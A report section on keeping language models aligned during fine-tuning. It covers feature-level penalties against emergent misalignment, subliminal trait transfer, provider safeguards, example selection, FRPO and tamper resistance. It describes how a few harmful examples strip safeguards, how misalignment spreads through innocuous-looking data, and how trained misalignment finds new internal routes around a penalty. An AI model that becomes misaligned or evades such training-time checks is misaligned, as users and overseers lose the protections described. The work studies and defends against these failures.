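A KL penalty restrains every change in the model's output, wanted or not. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, restrain only a few internal features that seem to cause misalignment. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activations into many thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. The search has three steps:

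1. Deliberately train a misaligned model, and find the features whose average activity differs most from the original's.
2. Strengthen each candidate in the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and reverse it in the misaligned model to see whether that repairs it.
3. Rank the features that pass by how strongly they affect behaviour before the text becomes incoherent, and keep the best 20.

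During customisation, a penalty then applies whenever one of these features moves in the harmful direction. For features that rise with misalignment, it is

$$L_{\text{block}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_k \max\big(0,\ z_k^{\text{current}}-z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$. If a feature's activity was 2 and rises to 5, it contributes 9. If it falls to 1, it contributes nothing. Features that fall with misalignment have the mirror image of this penalty. Unlike the other techniques that stay close to a reference model, this one allows the model to become better aligned than it was.

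Training Llama 3.1 8B on incorrect financial advice made 40% of its answers to general questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no side effects. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. The penalty acts on layer 20 of 32, so later layers can adapt around it. Freezing those layers reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with little loss of coherence.

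Features found with financial advice also worked in all six fields where the team tested transfer, including code vulnerabilities. At one setting, the average reduction across them was 93%, and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. The trade-off was better than with a KL penalty or either "evil" training method. This transfer is somewhat unexpected because Li and colleagues found that the direction of misalignment can differ between datasets. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, it became more misaligned. A set of 20 features may cover several such directions.

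After more than one pass over the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the later layers were frozen, so they were not the only way around the constraint. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the failed model again, they found new harmful features in layer 20 that the penalty didn't cover. Blocking these as well kept misalignment lower. Training seems to have produced the same behaviour through other internal routes, as one would expect if the data keep rewarding a general change.

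### Traits passed on through innocuous-looking data

A careful reader could object to something in all these datasets, or at least notice it, but in subliminal learning the data look innocent. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes how researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Screening the data for harmful content can't detect this, so a safeguard that acts during training would be especially useful.

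Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (September 2026) tested a KL penalty for this purpose in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They told "teacher" models to love a certain animal and had them solve mathematics problems, then removed any solution that mentioned the animal. Five "student" models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights trained on the remaining solutions. Without the penalty, the students' probability of naming the teacher's animal as their favourite rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. It rose by only 0.9 points with a KL penalty that stayed at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then faded to zero. Mathematics scores rose nearly as much with the penalty (22.2 points) as without it (23.0 points).

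They compared different timings in another experiment, in which a teacher solved the problems in French. The developer wants the student to learn the mathematics but keep answering English questions in English. The table shows the share of answers in French, averaged over training, and the final accuracy in mathematics.

| KL penalty | Answers in French | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
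| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

An early penalty prevented nearly all the unwanted change and kept most of the learning. A constant penalty was not meaningfully safer and lost two-thirds of the gain in mathematics. A late penalty did poorly at both preventing unwanted change and preserving learning, because the student had already learned the unwanted behaviour.

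These results seem to conflict with those for the narrowly bad medical models, which became generally misaligned once researchers lifted the penalty. The difference may be in how well the narrow and general solutions fit the data. A student that answers in French only when a prompt resembles the training problems can probably fit the data as well as one that always answers in French, so lifting the penalty should change little. With bad medical advice, the general solution had the lower loss. Temporary penalties may therefore work for incidental habits but fail when a broad change consistently fits the data better.

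No one has confirmed that early penalties stop misalignment from spreading through innocuous-looking data. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transmit misalignment through such data with their small models, so their evidence covers only two other traits, a model's favourite animal and the language of its answers.

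## Who controls the training run

Replay, KL penalties and the other techniques that act during training work only if whoever runs the training chooses to use them. A provider may train a model on data a customer uploads. A company may download a model's weights and do the training itself, in good faith. Or a user may train the model specifically to remove its safeguards.

### Imposed, voluntary or irrelevant

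A provider that trains on its own computers controls the data, the loss and the finished model. Whether or not the customer agrees, it can screen the uploaded examples, mix in refusals, add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, test the result and refuse to release it. It can also filter requests and answers once the model is in use. The obstacles are mostly practical. Replay makes training more expensive, and a KL penalty set too high can stop a model learning a legitimate task, as happened when the task was redefined arithmetic.

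This control offers protection only if the provider uses it well. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes how researchers overrode many of the safeguards of two models with ten harmful examples. Doing this through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service cost $0.20.

Some providers also train models made by other companies. Amazon lets customers fine-tune Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS on its servers. It could impose safeguards on these runs too, but it usually won't have the original alignment data, so replay would have to use public or self-generated examples. A customer who dislikes the safeguards can also download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

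A company that trains downloaded weights itself can use any of these techniques, because it has the weights and can keep a frozen copy, but doing so is voluntary. Somebody at the company has to know that the training could weaken the model's refusals, and the loss won't show up in scores on the new task. Locai Labs, for example, chose to use replay when it trained Jupiter-N from Nemotron's weights.

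A user who wants to remove a model's safeguards will not use any of these techniques, so they offer no protection in that case. If that user has the weights, the only technical protection left is whatever the developer built into the weights before release.

### What the providers disclose

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's schedule, organisations that had never used the service lost access in May 2026, and those that had stopped using their customised models lost access in July. Remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and all customised versions of them shut down on 14 January.

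According to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI tests each customised model after training in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category was responsible. The guide does not state the pass marks. None of the categories covers sycophancy, over-refusal or the broad misalignment that can follow training on insecure code.

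The guide doesn't mention replay or a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it is unclear whether OpenAI uses either in supervised training. It does suggest that customers whose models fail consult OpenAI's published rules for ideas for further training data, which amounts to voluntary replay with supplied answers.

For preference tuning, where the customer supplies pairs of better and worse answers, OpenAI does disclose a control of this kind. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide describes a setting called beta, between 0 and 2, with higher values keeping the model closer to its previous behaviour. In the standard version of the method, the loss for one pair is

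$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}$$

where $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one, relative to the starting model. To bring the loss down to 0.1, $m$ has to reach 22.5 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 1.1 if $\beta$ is 2. A high setting therefore lets the model satisfy the customer's preferences with a small change. But the customer chooses the setting, and the comparison covers only the customer's own prompts, which may include nothing that calls for a refusal.

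Amazon is much more open about replay. In December 2025, its cloud computing business, AWS, announced Nova Forge, a service that lets customers mix their data with data Amazon used to train its Nova models (*Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). AWS News' *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) summarises a test in which Nova 2 Lite learned to classify customer feedback. Training on the customer's data alone raised its classification score from 0.39 to 0.55, but its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 75% to 47%. With 25% Nova data in the mix, MMLU accuracy was 74% and the classification score rose by 0.12 instead of 0.17. The summary gives no figures for refusals.

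Whether the mix protects refusals depends on what the customer puts in it. AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* guide lists a "responsible AI" category among the Nova data. In its sample recipe for the first generation of text models, half the examples come from the customer and 1% of the other half are responsible-AI examples, or one for every 100 customer examples. Zhang and colleagues' *DataRx* used the same ratio, which protected Llama 3 well or made it much less safe, depending on the examples. The sample recipe for customising Nova 2 on images and video has no responsible-AI category, and the worked example in AWS's *Nova Data Mixing* guide replays only code and mathematics.

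Mixing is also optional. AWS advises customers who care only about their own task to train the finished model without it. It advises those who also want good general performance to start from an earlier version of Nova, taken before its safety training. That version has no trained refusals to preserve, so it would have to learn them from the responsible-AI examples.

AWS also says it uses a "robust adaptation method" to minimise changes to the safety and fairness of its base models. It doesn't explain the method, which could be a penalty for moving away from the starting model or something else. It makes customers responsible for testing their own applications and offers benchmarks for comparing the customised model with the original.

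Amazon keeps some control after training. By default it moderates the answers of deployed Nova models. Approved customers can relax this for some kinds of content, but they can't switch off certain protections, such as those for children. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* page describes automatic classifiers for detecting misuse of deployed models.

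Microsoft also offers fine-tuning through its Foundry service (Microsoft, *Beyond the Prompt*, 2026). In February 2026 it extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers, according to the company blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). According to documentation from March 2025, Microsoft screened the uploaded data before training and stopped the job if it found content above a set level of harm. It then tested the finished model for harmful answers before making it available. Neither check shows whether Microsoft used replay or a penalty during training.

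The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe can catch a model that has become dangerous in the ways they test for. They don't prevent the loss of alignment, and a customer whose model fails the checks still has to find a way to train it safely.

### Choosing which examples to train on

A provider could reduce the loss without any safety data by leaving out the customer's most damaging examples. Bach and colleagues' selection method does this by dropping examples with extreme training losses from each batch, then training on the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median.

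If an example produces a large gradient, the aligned model's answer differs greatly from the target answer, so training on that example may undo part of the alignment training. Bach and colleagues tested this by training on 3,000 of the 15,000 harmless examples in Dolly, selected in different ways. The table shows attack success rates.

| Examples chosen | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
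| None (before training) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Nearest the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Limiting the size of each update helps, but selecting which examples the model learns from helps more. When the team trained Qwen 2.5 on four tasks in sequence, capping the gradients lowered the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selection lowered it to 10.2%.

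Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered attack success by a further 2 to 5 points on the three models, but it also lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Selection also preserved other skills. Qwen 3 4B lost 32.5 points in mathematics after plain training on medical questions, but only 2.5 after training on selected examples.

Customers may object if a provider discards four-fifths of their data, but such strict selection may not be necessary. On Qwen 3, keeping 60% of each batch gave an attack success rate of 6.6%, compared with 6.0% for keeping 20% and 16.6% for plain training. Only about 68% of the examples pass the loss filter, so when a provider keeps 60%, the gradient ranking removes only about 8% of the batch. Most of the benefit on this model may therefore come from dropping examples with extreme losses. If so, providers could get most of that benefit with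 much less computation, because most of the method's extra computation comes from calculating separate gradients.

One weakness of the method is that it ranks examples only against others in the same batch. If a customer's dataset is all one-word labels, which tend to produce large gradients, the median example will have a large gradient too. The same goes for a dataset of only harmful answers. Selection seems a useful addition to a provider's checks for harmless tasks, which are what Bach and colleagues tested, but it can't replace screening.

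### Preparing the model before release

Methods that act during customisation work only if whoever does the training follows the procedure, as *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) points out. They don't help when a company trains downloaded weights and takes no precautions. The paper's alternative, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), changes the developer's own safety training so that ordinary customisation does less harm later.

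Ordinary safety training with reinforcement learning seeks the model whose answers earn the highest average reward. That model may be fragile, with a reward that drops sharply after a small change. FRPO instead looks for a model whose reward stays high even in the worst of the models near it:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \Big[\min_{Q:\ D(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,r(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,D(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{start}})$$

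Here $p_\theta$ is the model in safety training, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q$ is any model that later customisation might produce within a KL divergence of $\rho$. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from $p_{\text{start}}$, the model before safety training. The limit $\rho$ applies to the divergence averaged over prompts, so $Q$ may change a lot on some prompts if it changes little on others.

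Nobody could train every nearby model to find the worst one. Fortunately, the inner problem has an exact solution, and for a fixed trade-off $\lambda$ between low reward and distance, the quantity to maximise for each prompt becomes

$$-\lambda\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

This needs only the model's own answers. Suppose one model gives a safe answer (reward 1) 95% of the time and a harmful one (reward 0) 5% of the time, while another always gives a slightly flawed answer (reward 0.9). Under ordinary training, the first model scores higher because its average reward is 0.95. With $\lambda=0.2$, the formula weights a harmful answer about 148 times as heavily as a safe one, so the first model scores only 0.58 while the second still scores 0.9. The first model already has a harmful habit that later training could amplify.

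When $\lambda$ is very large, the formula reduces to the ordinary average, and FRPO becomes GRPO, a common method that rewards each answer relative to others the model wrote for the same prompt. FRPO requires no more computation than GRPO.

Sabbaghi and colleagues gave safety training to Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two chat models without strong safeguards, using 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. Some copies trained with GRPO and others with FRPO. The team then customised them in three ways:

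- supervised training on Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions that weakened refusals in earlier studies
- supervised training on school mathematics
- reinforcement learning for helpfulness, on 15,000 prompts from a public dataset called UltraFeedback

After both kinds of supervised training, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models and gave less harmful answers. After mathematics training, the difference was larger for Mistral, which lost more safety. The paper plots these results as curves without stating the rates, so it is hard to say how much protection a developer should expect. In a further test on Mistral, FRPO did better across all 48 combinations of data, learning rate and training method.

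The results were less favourable for reinforcement learning for helpfulness. All the models became less safe, partly because they learned to write longer answers, which made their harmful answers more detailed. Smaller values of $\lambda$ preserved more safety but made the models slightly less helpful. This training directly rewards something that conflicts with refusing, so preparing the model improves the trade-off between safety and helpfulness but doesn't remove it.

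Reduced learning alone does not explain why the FRPO models were safer. After mathematics training, Mistral solved 56.2% of school problems with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, and the two methods produced almost the same scores for general knowledge and programming. FRPO also didn't seem to increase over-refusal. Refusing a harmless prompt earned a reward near zero, and FRPO gives low rewards extra weight, so its models did slightly better on the harmless training prompts.

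The clearest numbers come from a test of mathematical skill, not safety. The team trained Qwen 2.5 Math 7B to solve about 73% of 500 competition problems, then customised it on 25,000 programming examples. The table shows accuracy in mathematics and programming.

| Earlier training | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, $\lambda=10$ | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
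| FRPO, $\lambda=2$ | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

With the best setting, FRPO prevented 22 of the 31 points lost after GRPO, with little or no loss of programming performance. A developer can estimate that setting without trying them all by dividing the standard deviation of the rewards by roughly $\sqrt{2\rho}$. The best value was 0.2 in safety training, and rewards varied about ten times as much in mathematics.

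FRPO also works alongside replay. Mixing the mathematics data with the FRPO model's own new answers to 5% of the safety prompts helped the model keep more of its safety. A company that takes precautions can therefore add to the protection that a prepared model already has. The team also tested a version of GRPO designed for stability under small changes to the weights instead of the outputs. It did better than plain GRPO but worse than FRPO, perhaps because equal changes in the weights can have very different effects on a model's answers.

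The main reason for caution is that the tests don't show how well FRPO would resist training on harmful answers, which pushes the model directly towards the low-reward behaviour. All three customisations used harmless data, and Sabbaghi and colleagues chose the size of the neighbourhood to match customisation that leaves a model useful. They found that helpfulness collapsed once the divergence passed about 0.3 nats per token, and a company acting in good faith would stop well before that.

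### Earlier attempts at tamper resistance

Several research groups had already tried to protect models against users who want to remove their safeguards. Tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR), a method from 2024, repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests so that it gives incoherent answers. Representation noising pushes the model's internal representations of harmful content towards random noise.

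In later tests, modest changes to the attacker's training settings or data often defeated such defences, even when they had held up in the original experiments. A defence has to withstand every training recipe an attacker might try, since one that works is enough. Training on harmful examples could also still undo the refusals that Qi and colleagues had extended beyond the first few tokens.

Resistance can also make a model less useful to honest customers. When Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a TAR version of Llama 3 on mathematics, its helpfulness score fell to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave fewer harmful answers, but largely because it gave few useful answers of any kind. A version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking did better, staying safer than the FRPO model after mathematics training, though it refused less often than the FRPO model after training on Alpaca.

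### When a company that modifies a model takes on duties

The law could give companies a reason to take precautions when they train downloaded weights. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk.

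As an indicative test, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider itself if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk. For ordinary general-purpose models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data.

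This kind of customisation falls far below that threshold. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of the computing power would be enough to train on about 5 trillion more. A customer with 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each has 2.5 million tokens, or one two-millionth of those 5 trillion.

The computing power used in training is also a poor guide to how much safety a model loses. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, training on 100 harmless examples was enough to make Llama 3.1 8B answer most harmful requests. Neither a company that did this by accident nor a user who did it on purpose would become a provider under this test.
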